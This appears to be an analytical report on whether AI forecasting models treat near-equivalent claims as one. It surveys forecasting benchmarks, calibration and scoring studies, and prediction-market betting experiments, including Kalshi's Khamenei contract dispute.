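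A pull towards 50% could skew the test in the opposite direction. Zhu and Griffiths explain that pull with a model in which the forecaster draws a few mental samples and combines them with a prior expectation. With ten samples and a prior that treats every probability as equally likely, a forecaster whose underlying estimate was 2% would report 10% on average, and so would seem to expect too many divergences. Their data came from models now several generations old, so newer ones may not have this bias.

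### The closest existing tests

No published study appears to have run this test in full. Several have run parts of it.

| Study | What the models estimated | Pairs of claims | What the answers were compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Griffiths | The probability of each claim without the other | 24 pairs about weather and politics | The laws of probability |
| Paleka and colleagues | In one check, the probability of one claim without the other | Questions rated as relevant to each other | The laws of probability |
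| Saguillo and colleagues | Which combinations of answers were possible | Polymarket contracts, mostly on US elections | The researchers' own judgement |
| ForecastBench | The probabilities of all four combinations | Questions from the same source | Outcomes, or crowd forecasts until a question resolved |

In one of Zhu and Griffiths' 24 pairs, the two claims were nearly equivalent. They asked models for the probability that the weather on a random day in England in 2025 would be "normal" but not "typical", and the reverse. The published results combine all the pairs, so they do not show whether any model answered zero to either question. Nobody could have checked the answers against the actual weather, because neither word had resolution criteria.

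Paleka and colleagues' "but" check requires the probability of "P or Q" to equal the probability of P plus the probability of "Q but not P". The o1-mini model failed it 60% of the time on questions from forecasting sites and 63% of the time on news questions. That suggests the model was poor at handling cases where one claim is true and the other is false, but the claims were chosen for being related, and most related claims often differ in this way.

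The election study by Saguillo and colleagues is closest to a yes/no version of the test. They asked the model to list every possible combination of answers, so a model that treated two contracts as the same would leave out the combinations where the contracts differ. This is how they found the errors described earlier. But such a list cannot show whether a model assigns a divergence a 1% or a 30% chance.

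In the first version of their study, Capponi and colleagues checked predictions about pairs against outcomes, but many of the pairs were too loosely related to test for collapse.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) came closest to the full test. Half of its 1,000 questions combined two ordinary questions and asked for the probabilities of all four combinations, including "the first but not the second". The researchers tested 17 models from 2024 and earlier, which did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. With the combined questions included, the best model, GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.130. Expert human forecasters had not answered the combined questions, so the researchers estimated their score, 0.076, by multiplying their separate forecasts as if the events were independent.

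The poor scores on ForecastBench are not evidence of collapse, because the benchmark isn't designed to select pairs of claims that almost always agree. A model could lose points by misjudging how a recession affects share prices, for instance. But the benchmark could easily be adapted. Many of its questions come from templates filled with public data, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% in a month. Pairing that question with the same question at 11% would create two claims that rarely diverge. Karger and colleagues could use their existing system to collect and score forecasts for all four combinations, although these claims could diverge only when the rise reached 10% but not 11%.

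## Whether accuracy scores reveal the error and stronger models make it less

Most forecasting benchmarks use separate questions, not pairs of near-equivalent claims, and average the scores once the outcomes are known. Treating two near-equivalent claims as one lowers the average score so little that a high-ranking forecaster could still be making this error. AI systems now do about as well on these benchmarks as the best human forecasters, but that doesn't show that they have stopped making it. In forecasts of fast growth that suddenly stops, stronger models have done worse than weaker ones by one common measure.

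### What a false 99.9% costs

If two contracts agree 98% of the time, a forecaster who gives a 98% probability of agreement gets the best possible expected score. For any other forecast *p*, the expected penalty is (*p* − 0.98)² under the Brier score and 0.98 × ln(0.98/*p*) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/(1 − *p*)) under the log score.

| Forecast that the contracts will agree | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log penalty |
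|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0009 | 0.012 |
| 98% | 0 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.041 |
| 100% | 0.0004 | Infinite |

The Brier score ranks a forecaster who is three percentage points too cautious below one who rules out a divergence, while the log score ranks them in the opposite order.

According to Liptay and colleagues, the BTF-2 benchmark can detect a difference of 0.004 between two agents' Brier scores. Even if every question concerned a pair like this one, the average penalty for saying 99.9% would be about a tenth of that. If one question in twenty did, it would be about 0.00002.

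A purpose-built test could do much better. If two forecasters gave 98% and 99.9% to the same pairs of contracts and agreed on everything else, their expected difference in Brier score would reach two standard errors after about 870 independent pairs. With the log score, it would take about 420 pairs. The log penalty is more than a hundred times larger, but log scores also vary far more, so the required sample is only halved. In 420 pairs, the result would depend on about eight divergences.

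The log penalty also measures lost money. If a bettor split a whole bankroll between "agree" and "diverge" in proportion to the forecast probabilities, it would grow about 4% less per bet with a forecast of 99.9% for "agree" than with one of 98%, whatever the odds.

Calibration measures can miss the error too. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, point out that an overconfident forecaster can still get a good Brier score, so they also report a calibration error. They sort forecasts into ten equal ranges and compare the average forecast in each range with the share of events that happened. Forecasts of 98% and 99.9% both fall in the 90–100% range. If a forecaster says 99.9% when the right answer is 98%, and equally often says 92% when the right answer is 94%, the two errors can nearly cancel in that range's average.

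### How AI forecasters compare with people

The newest comparison comes from Metaculus, which runs tournaments between AI bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026.

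Results on ForecastBench are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

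That comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions were, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes another objection, that with several AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a financial interest in the answer.

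Wang and colleagues compared AI agents with market prices instead. They asked eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. On the 54 questions linked to Polymarket, the leading agents matched the market, and the best three scored slightly above it. Yet on about a quarter of all questions, the agents did worse on average than someone who always answered 50%. One recurring mistake was applying correct evidence to the wrong case, which resembles answering a different question from the one asked.

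These results show that AI agents are good at typical questions, but they provide very little evidence about how agents handle rare divergences. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus compared the two teams on 99 questions. Suppose five of those questions had each depended on a separate divergence with a 2% chance of happening. There would have been about a 90% chance that none happened, and in that case a forecaster who gave the usual outcome 99.9% would have scored slightly better than one who correctly gave it 98%. Because Metaculus uses logarithmic scoring, the overconfident forecaster would have lost many more points if a divergence had happened.

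AI systems may also be weaker at conditional questions, the type that matters most here. A forecaster can estimate a divergence rate by asking, for example, "If Central Park reaches the threshold, how likely is LaGuardia to miss it?" *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. They had no current measurements, but a new experiment was under way.

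### Agents that hold on to early forecasts

A forecaster who starts by treating two claims as one could still correct the mistake as evidence arrives. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents revise their forecasts by replaying the news from 24 December 2025 to late March 2026 one day at a time. Agents forecast 330 events, naming up to five possible answers for each event and giving each answer a probability. They could search the news up to the simulated date, change any forecast, and see the results of resolved questions.

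GPT-5.5, the best of the five models tested, ended the simulation with the right answer as its top choice on 24.8% of questions. When Goel and colleagues asked it each question separately, one day before the answer was due, it got 31.2% right, or about 21 more questions. The agent had access to the same news in both cases, so it had not made full use of that news during the simulation. Part of the difference may come from attention rather than from sticking to earlier answers, since the separate prompts also made the agent focus on one question at a time.

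Another experiment tested the effect of a bad start more directly. Every agent began with the forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest model. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all improved on them by similar amounts, but none reached zero, the score for making no forecasts, even though they had access to their poor scores.

Written notes sometimes made this worse. Goel and colleagues found cases where agents treated explanations and lessons from their earlier notes as established facts, and then made overconfident mistakes. But the three models that were also tested without the ability to save notes did worse without it. Notes also helped agents keep a sensible forecast when a search returned weak or outdated evidence.

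Goel and colleagues also describe GPT-5.5 as significantly overconfident. It gave a probability of at least 50% to 27.4% of its wrong final answers, and at least 75% to 9.1% of them. Those figures alone don't prove overconfidence, because even a calibrated forecaster is sometimes wrong at 75%. But GPT-5.5 answered only about 25% of all questions correctly, and wrong answers rated at least 50% made up about another 21%. Even if it rated every right answer at 50% or more, at most about 55% of the answers it rated that high were right. The actual share is probably lower.

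None of the FutureSim questions test whether agents confuse near-equivalent claims, but the findings suggest how the confusion could last. An agent might check two contracts, note that they settle on the same source, and keep relying on that note after one exchange changes its rules, as Kalshi did for its temperature contracts in August 2026.

### Forecasts of growth that stops

The main evidence that stronger models can do worse comes from Merrill and colleagues, whose study also includes the Brazilian inflation forecast described earlier. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, mostly on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then stop or fall. Something that has been growing will often keep growing over a short period but not over a longer one. A forecaster who treats "this has been growing" as equivalent to "this will keep growing" makes a mistake similar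 to collapse. But the study has no pairs of near-equivalent questions, so it is only indirect evidence about collapse.

For each quantity, a model gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast. The outcome should fall below the 90th percentile 90% of the time. Merrill and colleagues compared the models' accuracy with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A positive correlation means that stronger models forecast better.

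| Data | Correlation between capability and accuracy at long range |
|---|---|
| Simulated strategy games | −0.42 |
| Synthetic epidemics | −0.62 |
| Synthetic straight-line growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| US measles, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Twelve episodes of hyperinflation, 12–48 months ahead | −0.59 |

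AI players played the games in Freeciv, an open-source game in which civilisations compete to build empires. The researchers stopped each game partway through, gave the models a written report on the state of the world, and asked them to predict later values such as a civilisation's treasury or number of cities. Stronger models did better at the shortest range, with a correlation of +0.67, and worse at the longest. This reversal appeared in all four quantities that often fall, but not in the number of technologies, which cannot fall, or in the overall score. Of those four, only the treasury gave a significant result by itself.

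The synthetic epidemics were a more controlled test. Each grew exponentially at first, and a public-health intervention later cut transmission. The models saw 60 days of unlabelled numbers from the rising phase and forecast up to 210 days ahead. In the control, the numbers rose in a straight line and then dropped suddenly. Stronger models did better there, so a sudden drop alone does not cause the reversal. One appendix describes the control's correlation as "null", which conflicts with the +0.61 in the main text, but under neither description did stronger models do worse.

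Growth always ended in the synthetic epidemics, and the researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and inflation data because growth had ended in those too. These tests therefore can't show how often stronger models would do worse in ordinary use. The measles data are better for that because they include every usable season in every state from 1928 to 1962, mild or severe, for 1,339 series in total. Stronger models did better two weeks ahead (a correlation of +0.64) and worse at 16 weeks. The 16-week result is fairly fragile, because without the three Mistral models the correlation weakens to about −0.20 and is no longer significant.

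### Two scores that rank the models differently

The study's accuracy measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores a whole distribution. It adds up, across all possible thresholds, the Brier scores for the forecasts that the outcome will be below each one. Lower is better. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

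In an invented example, two forecasters each give a 60% chance of 5,000 cases next month. One gives the other 40% to 20,000 cases, and the other gives it to 1,000,000. The outcome is 5,000. Both forecasts give a 40% chance of more than 10,000 cases, so both get a Brier score of 0.16 on that question, but their CRPS values are 2,400 and 159,200.

Merrill and colleagues turned the models' percentiles for the four game quantities into yes/no forecasts about one threshold. Stronger models had better Brier scores on these forecasts (a correlation of +0.50) but worse CRPS scores on the original percentiles (−0.51). In the measles data, stronger models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes.

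The models' upper estimates caused most of the difference. Stronger models detected the growth more clearly and raised their 90th percentile to follow it, while their 10th percentile was about as accurate as that of weaker models. When the growth stopped, the high estimates were far above the outcome. The stronger models' ranges were wider, mostly at the top, so these models had not become more certain of a single path.

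Across all models, the 90th percentile was above the outcome only 61% of the time in the games and 21% of the time for measles 16 weeks ahead, so the models' upper estimates were usually too low. Stronger models' upper estimates were better calibrated, coming closer to 90%, but their rarer overshoots were large enough to make their average CRPS worse. Someone betting on a single threshold might still prefer the stronger model, while someone whose losses grow with the size of the error might not.

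Merrill and colleagues recommend that benchmarks use CRPS, the log score, or Brier scores at several high thresholds. Their measles results suggest that the Brier scores work only if some thresholds are well above the usual outcomes. Benchmarks are starting to score whole distributions. FutureSearch does so for the numeric questions in BTF-3, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about percentiles to ForecastBench in the fall of 2026. But FutureSearch puts its numeric scores on the same scale as the Brier score, so it may penalize a wildly high estimate less than CRPS would.

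### Model size and post-training

A correlation across different companies' models can't show what makes stronger models overshoot, because the models differ in size, training data and much else. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared the base and "instruct" versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, at two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The base versions only continue text, while the instruct versions had gone through post-training to follow instructions and behave safely.

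All four continued the same 100 synthetic epidemics and 100 straight-line series, this time without a drop. The table gives the average CRPS at 210 days, excluding the most extreme results at both ends.

| Model | Epidemics | Straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 3,100 | 6.04 |
| 70B instruct | 1.1 million | 7.25 |
| 405B base | 67,000 | 5.77 |
| 405B instruct | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.77 |

Larger model size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the two together made them far worse than either did alone. At 70 billion parameters, post-training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the epidemics but hardly changed the median error. At 405 billion, it made the error at least ten times larger in 63% of the epidemics and raised the median error about 34-fold. In forecasts sixteen days ahead, post-training did not make the error ten times larger in any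 epidemic.

The largest errors are absurd as epidemic forecasts, since the simulated populations had at most a million people, but the prompts contained only a row of numbers and nothing to indicate that they counted people. Instruct models are normally given instructions in a chat format. These prompts had neither, which may account for some of the damage. Meta's post-training combines several methods, so the experiment can't show which one was responsible.

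### Where the effect shrank

Stronger models did not do worse on every series with ups and downs. For influenza, which grew less explosively than measles, the correlation between model strength and performance was slightly positive (+0.14 in modern US data) but not significant. With straight-line growth, stronger models did better even when the drop was permanent (+0.70).

Telling the models what the numbers measured often helped. For COVID-19, naming the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, so stronger models now did better. For house prices, the correlation rose by 0.86, from negative to positive. It rose by 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the synthetic epidemics, and did not change for hyperinflation. A vaguer hint, that "the current trend may or may not continue", made little difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation. A forecasting agent normally knows what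 it is forecasting and can look up more information, so the tests with unlabelled numbers probably exaggerate the problem for agents.

The settings were also unfavourable to strong models in one respect. In the tests on real data and synthetic series, the researchers set reasoning models to their minimum effort. More reasoning might have been expected to fix the problem, but the available evidence suggests otherwise:

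- In the strategy games, 11 models used their default reasoning. Among them, the long-range correlation was −0.56, compared with −0.42 for all 28 models, although with so few models it was not significant (p = 0.073). On the four quantities that often fall, it was −0.73 and significant.
- The researchers reran Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on 300 measles series with extended reasoning turned on. Their errors 16 and 20 weeks ahead changed little, though reasoning did help at some shorter ranges.

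The study shows that higher general capability did not remove this error in models up to early 2026. It has no results for models newer than Opus 4.6, so we can't tell from it whether later models still make the error.

### Calibration near 0% and 100%

Collapse turns a small probability into zero, but no published study appears to measure how well language models are calibrated below 2% or above 98%. Benchmark designers have little reason to include questions in these ranges, since most look trivial. When Bosse and colleagues wrote the questions later used in BTF-2, they at first planned to discard any that a simple forecaster put below 2% or above 98%. They kept these questions only because there were so few.

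As with divergence rates, mistakes in the answer key can outnumber events this unlikely. An expert checked 100 of Bosse and colleagues' automated resolutions and found two with the wrong yes/no answer. At that error rate, a forecaster who correctly said 99.9% would look overconfident.

A large relative difference between two very low or very high probabilities can have little effect on accuracy scores. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One said 1% and the other 2.2%. If 2.2% were right, the first forecaster's expected Brier score would be only 0.00014 worse than the other's, but it would value a contract on the treaty at less than half its fair price.

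Forecasts across the whole probability scale don't show a bias towards certainty that all models share. In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed research experiments and forecast events they had registered in advance. Averaged over all forecasts, GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave higher probabilities than the rates at which the events occurred, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave lower ones. A model whose probabilities are too low on average could still be too high in its 99% forecasts.

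Research on other kinds of forecasting model shows that an overall average can hide errors at the extremes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested general-purpose models that forecast series of numbers and found that those whose ranges were too narrow overall tended to be even more overconfident at the 10th and 90th percentiles. It recommends also testing much further out, at the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) likewise warns that a forecast can look calibrated overall without being calibrated for extreme events.

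*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) checks for this in weather forecasts by dividing the number of extreme events that happened by the number the forecasts implied. A ratio near one means the forecasts gave such events about the right probability on average. The same ratio could be used in the comparison of stated and observed divergence rates suggested earlier. If an agent gave each of 2,000 pairs a 0.1% chance of divergence, its forecasts would imply two divergences. If the true rate were 2%, there would be about 40, and the ratio would be about 20.

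## What betting and trading experiments show about the cost

A forecasting error too small to show up in an accuracy score can still lose a lot of money if the stake is large. Researchers have let language models bet on thousands of past prediction-market contracts in simulations and trade about 130 live ones. The agents lost money through fees, bad timing, oversized stakes and weak forecasts. The researchers did not attribute any loss to agents confusing claims that almost always go together, and the main live trial left out some of the contracts where that confusion seems most likely.

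### A dollar on every contract

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark of questions from live Kalshi contracts. It covered 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sports. Every model saw the same news and prices and gave a probability for each contract. A simulated bettor then spent one dollar on each contract, buying whichever side was cheaper relative to the model's forecast.

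Every model lost money. GPT-5 did best, getting back about 94 cents per dollar, compared with 91 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 81 for Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5 lost money even though its forecasts were slightly more accurate than the market's prices, with a Brier score of 0.184 against 0.187 (lower is better).

Much of the loss probably came from the cost of placing bets. A forecaster that repeated the market's prices got back 90 cents per dollar. YES and NO together can cost more than a dollar, so a bettor with no opinion loses on average. This comparison is rough because the published betting rule buys YES when the forecast equals the price, so the baseline may show what happens to someone who buys YES on everything.

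Several models were more accurate than the market long before an event but less accurate in the last few hours, when traders absorbed breaking news faster. For this reason, Yang and colleagues left out forecasts made within three hours of resolution.

A side experiment on what models remember includes a small case of collapse. When asked which song topped the Billboard Hot 100 on 13 July 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the number one song from the chart dated 15 July and treated the two dates as equivalent. No bet depended on the answer, so this case doesn't show a financial cost.

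### A small model that traded too much

*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed the order books of four Kalshi events from January 2026: a Bitcoin price, the high temperature in New York, and two American football games. Its language-model agent ran on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The agent started each event with $1,000 and could trade every five minutes.

| Trader | Profit | Contracts traded |
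|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | −$110.62 | 2,077 |
| Random trades | −$5.13 | 83 |
| A simple price-pattern rule | +$66.68 | 714 |

The model lost about 5 cents per contract and the random trader about 6, so the model's larger loss came from trading 25 times as much. Fees explain only part of the model's loss, at most about $36 for 2,077 contracts at Kalshi's highest fee in the simulation, 1.75 cents per contract. Arora and Malpani attribute the loss to aggressive trading and positions that settled badly.

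The agent made $7.49 on the New York temperature contracts, but this profit doesn't show whether it understood how they settle. The regular updates it received listed its cash, positions, prices and the time left, but apparently not the resolution criteria. If it never saw the criteria, the experiment couldn't test whether it would read them carefully.

### Betting more where the forecast differs most

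Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, ask why accurate forecasters lose money, and propose a betting rule that should prevent it. In its simplest form, the bettor buys contracts in proportion to the gap between the forecast *p* and the price *q*, and buys NO if the gap is negative. If the true probability is *t* and the bettor buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts, the expected profit before costs is

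2(*p* − *q*)(*t* − *q*) = [(*q* − *t*)² − (*p* − *t*)²] + (*p* − *q*)².

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage over the market in expected Brier score. The last term is the squared disagreement between them, which is never negative. A forecaster who is more accurate than the market therefore makes money on average, as long as fees and price changes caused by the bet don't exceed the sum of the two terms. A less accurate forecaster can also profit. If the forecast is 90%, the price is 50 cents and the true probability is 60%, the forecast is further from the truth than the price is, but the bettor still makes 0.08 on average because the forecast and the true probability are both above the price.

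The formula also shows why betting returns are a poor way to detect collapse. Suppose an agent reads only a contract's title and gives it a 90% chance, when the right probability under the rules is 40%. If the price is 40 cents, the agent's poor Brier score and its large disagreement with the market cancel exactly, and it breaks even before costs. If other traders have partly made the same mistake and pushed the price to 60 cents, the agent loses 0.12 on average. So misreading a contract loses the most money when other traders misread it in the same direction. Misreading also leads to a large stake, because the rule bets most where the agent and the market disagree most.

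Gu and colleagues applied the rule to 94,453 forecasts on resolved Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, from 18 combinations of model and prompt. The simulation used archived prices and assumed the bets did not move them. The table gives six of the results as percentages of the money spent.

| Model | From accuracy | From disagreement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
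| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 |

Six of the 18 had returns significantly above zero, and five of those six were also more accurate than the market. Stake size made a large difference. According to the published comparisons, Claude Fable 5's forecasts would have returned only about 2% with equal bets on every contract.

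The study's version of the Kelly rule did far worse, losing practically the whole bankroll for 17 of the 18. However, the formula printed in the paper is wrong for NO bets. It divides the gap between the forecast and the price *q* by 1 − *q* for both sides, but the divisor for NO should be *q*. At a price of 95 cents and a forecast of 75%, the printed formula stakes four times the bankroll on NO, while the standard one stakes about 21%. If the simulation used the formula as printed, we can learn little about the Kelly rule from these losses.

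In an earlier set of forecasts from the same study, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 235B and DeepSeek R1 differed from the market by at least 90 percentage points on about 4% of their bets. They picked the winning side in only 2.7% of those cases, and the bets lost 58% of the money spent. These bets may be a good place to look for misread contracts, because an agent that mistook one claim for another could easily disagree with the market this strongly. Stale news or a bad guess could also produce such a disagreement, and the study doesn't sort the bets by cause.

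### A live trial and the contracts it avoided

The same researchers let Gemini 3 Pro trade on Kalshi with $200 of real money for 26 days in April and May 2026. The agent received each contract's title, rules and prices, could search the web, and reconsidered its positions every two hours. It traded in 129 markets and ended with $360.67, a gain of 80% after $26.31 in fees. A few trades made most of the profit, and without the three best and three worst the gain was 24%.

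The trial shows that an agent can make money despite fees and thin order books, but Gu and colleagues chose the contracts carefully. Among those they left out were:

- "Mentions" contracts, on whether a person will say a particular word or phrase. Models had done substantially worse on these in earlier data.
- Contracts that stayed open for trading more than an hour after the real outcome, because the model could confuse the closing time with the time of the event.
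- A contract on the top AI model of the month, whose rules did not name the ranking that would decide it.

These exclusions were sensible for testing a betting rule, but they removed some of the contracts best suited to revealing collapse. "The chief executive will discuss Bitcoin" and "the chief executive will say 'Bitcoin'" are usually true together, but a mentions contract pays only on the second. A contract's trading deadline and the date of its event can be confused in a similar way. The trial's profit is therefore evidence about contracts with clear rules and shouldn't be generalized to all of Kalshi.

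Models may do badly on mentions contracts for reasons other than misreading them. For example, the speaker may know about the bets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how Coinbase's chief executive ended an earnings call by reading out words that traders had bet on, including "Bitcoin" and "Staking". An agent could understand such a contract perfectly and still fail to predict a joke like this. Gu and colleagues don't report why the models' forecasts failed.

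The contract on the top AI model had a different problem, because several rankings could have decided it and they can disagree on a given day. Even by reading carefully, the agent could not have learned which one Kalshi would use, although later versions named the LM Arena leaderboard. The paper lists this exclusion separately from the criteria it fixed in advance, so it is unclear whether the agent had already bet on the contract.

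### Profits from noticing a difference

Two of the trades that Gu and colleagues describe in detail made money because the agent distinguished between claims that other traders seem to have treated as the same.

One Kalshi contract was on whether President Trump would sign any executive orders from 19 to 25 April 2026. News that week focused on an order about mental-health treatments, and YES cost 66 cents. Gemini 3 found that the president had signed that order on 18 April, a day too early to count. It lowered its probability to 31% and bought NO at 37 cents. The president signed no orders that week, and the agent made $19.23. In eight earlier forecasts, it had agreed with a market price of about 77 cents. Those forecasts may have reflected how often the president signs orders, or the agent may have made the same mistake as the traders it later bet against.

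The other trade, in March before the 26-day trial, was on whether the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The reserve had held 415.44 million for weeks, but the government had announced a release of 172 million barrels. The agent at first gave YES a 13% chance and bought NO. On 30 March it worked out that the official report gives the reserve's level as of 7:00 a.m. on Fridays, and that the government had awarded the first release contracts only that Friday. The oil leaving the reserve would therefore not appear in the next report. The agent then bought 81 YES contracts at 12 cents and sold them the next day at 87 cents, for a profit of $60.75.

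The agent's total profit on the petroleum contract was only $45.65. The remaining $15 or so went on earlier position changes and small later bets, which the paper doesn't separate. The agent may have lost some of it by treating "the government is releasing oil" as "the official figure will fall in time". If so, this is the closest these experiments come to measuring a loss from treating two claims as one, but the published totals aren't detailed enough to confirm it.

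Gemini 3 also caught an inconsistency in a simulated bet on January rainfall in Dallas. The market gave "more than 3 inches" a higher probability than "more than 2 inches", which is impossible, so the agent gave the market's prices less weight. The researchers selected this success, as they did the live trades. The three cases show that a model from late 2025 could make such distinctions and profit from them, but they don't show how often it failed to.

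### The contract on Khamenei leaving power

In early 2026, Polymarket and Kalshi both had contracts on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader by various dates. Under Polymarket's rules, as Astral Codex Ten quoted them in January, he counted as out if he resigned, was detained, "otherwise loses his position", or could not fulfil his duties. Kalshi's title was "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", but if he left solely because he had died, Kalshi would settle the contract at the last traded price before his death, according to the listing in Solflare's *Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?*.

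Khamenei died in the strikes on Iran on Saturday, 28 February. Polymarket resolved its market to Yes, according to Next Event Horizon's *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*. Kalshi settled its market at 39.5 cents and refunded fees, The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* reports. Anyone who had bought YES on Kalshi for less than 39.5 cents still made a profit, but the payout was far below the dollar that the market's title suggested. WYSU (2026) reports that Kalshi told users it had designed the rules to stop people from profiting from death, and many traders felt cheated by what one called a "fine-print 'death carveout'". Kalshi itself lost $2.2 million after a series of conflicting clarifications, according to the trade publication InGame.

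For a leader in his eighties, death was hardly a remote way to leave office, so an agent that overlooked the clause would have badly misjudged the contract's value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he had a 10% chance of leaving alive before the deadline and a 20% chance of dying in office. Reading only the title, an agent would value YES at 30 cents. Under Kalshi's rules, YES pays a dollar in the first case and the last traded price in the second. If the price stays at its fair value *v* until a death, then

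*v* = 0.10 + 0.20 × *v*,

which gives *v* = 12.5 cents. If other traders ignore the clause and keep the price at 30 cents, YES is worth 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.30, or 16 cents. Even then, an agent that paid 30 cents would be paying nearly twice what the contract was worth. The fair price depends partly on how many other people have misread the rules.

Polymarket's broader wording did not settle everything either. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that on 3 March Polymarket had still not paid out on the version with a 28 February deadline. Traders had wagered more than $115 million since mid-January and were arguing over the timeline of the attack. "Khamenei died in the strikes that began on 28 February" and "Khamenei was out by the deadline" had looked like the same claim until the payout depended on the difference.

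Astral Codex Ten gives other examples from the two exchanges. A Kalshi contract on the audience for the 2025 Oscars settled on the first figure *The New York Times* published, although the newspaper reported a higher one the next day. A Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on a research institute's maps. It resolved Yes after the institute's map briefly showed a capture that had not happened, a change the institute later called unapproved. Such cases are a small share of the roughly 6,000 contracts the two exchanges resolve each month, by the same article's estimate.

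In all these accounts, human traders or Kalshi itself lost money. None mentions an AI agent that lost money because a contract's rules differed from its title.

### Bets that do not match stated beliefs

An agent could know that one claim is sometimes true when another is false, and still bet as if the two always went together. Two studies compare what models say they believe with what they do, but only for one claim at a time.

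Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on open questions from Metaculus. They obtained each model's probability both by asking for a number and by measuring how strongly the model favoured "T" over "F" as its answer. They then showed the model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs, with the goal of maximising either its expected winnings or the expected logarithm of its winnings. A model should buy YES if its probability is higher than the market's and NO if it is lower.

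No model chose the side that matched its stated belief more than 79% of the time under any combination of method and goal, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side more than half the time. Poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the main cause, because most of the models bet correctly on simple examples such as a fair coin. The models also made closely matching choices under the two goals, so their bets were fairly consistent with each other even though they often contradicted the models' stated beliefs.

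Seeing the market price could have changed the models' beliefs. That might justify a smaller bet, but a belief that moved only part of the way towards the price would still favor the same side. Noise is a more plausible explanation for a bet on the wrong side when the belief and the price are close, because a small error in measuring the belief can then change which side is correct.

*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reported milder results. The researchers gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout cases from four medical tasks, and ran GPT-5 at both high and minimal reasoning effort. In one session the model gave the probability that a patient had a condition, and in another it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers then tested whether knowing if the patient actually had the condition helped to predict the model's choice,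 beyond what its stated probability predicted. If it did, the choice must have used information that the stated probability left out. This test didn't require them to assume how bad each kind of mistake was.

All 16 combinations of task and model setting failed the strict version of this test, but by different amounts. Knowing the true condition improved predictions of the model's choice by anything from nothing to about 23%, and by 0.2% to 11.5% for GPT-5 at high effort. But in 15 of the 16 combinations, the models' yes-or-no choices moved consistently in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities are often a useful guide to behaviour but need checking for each model and task.

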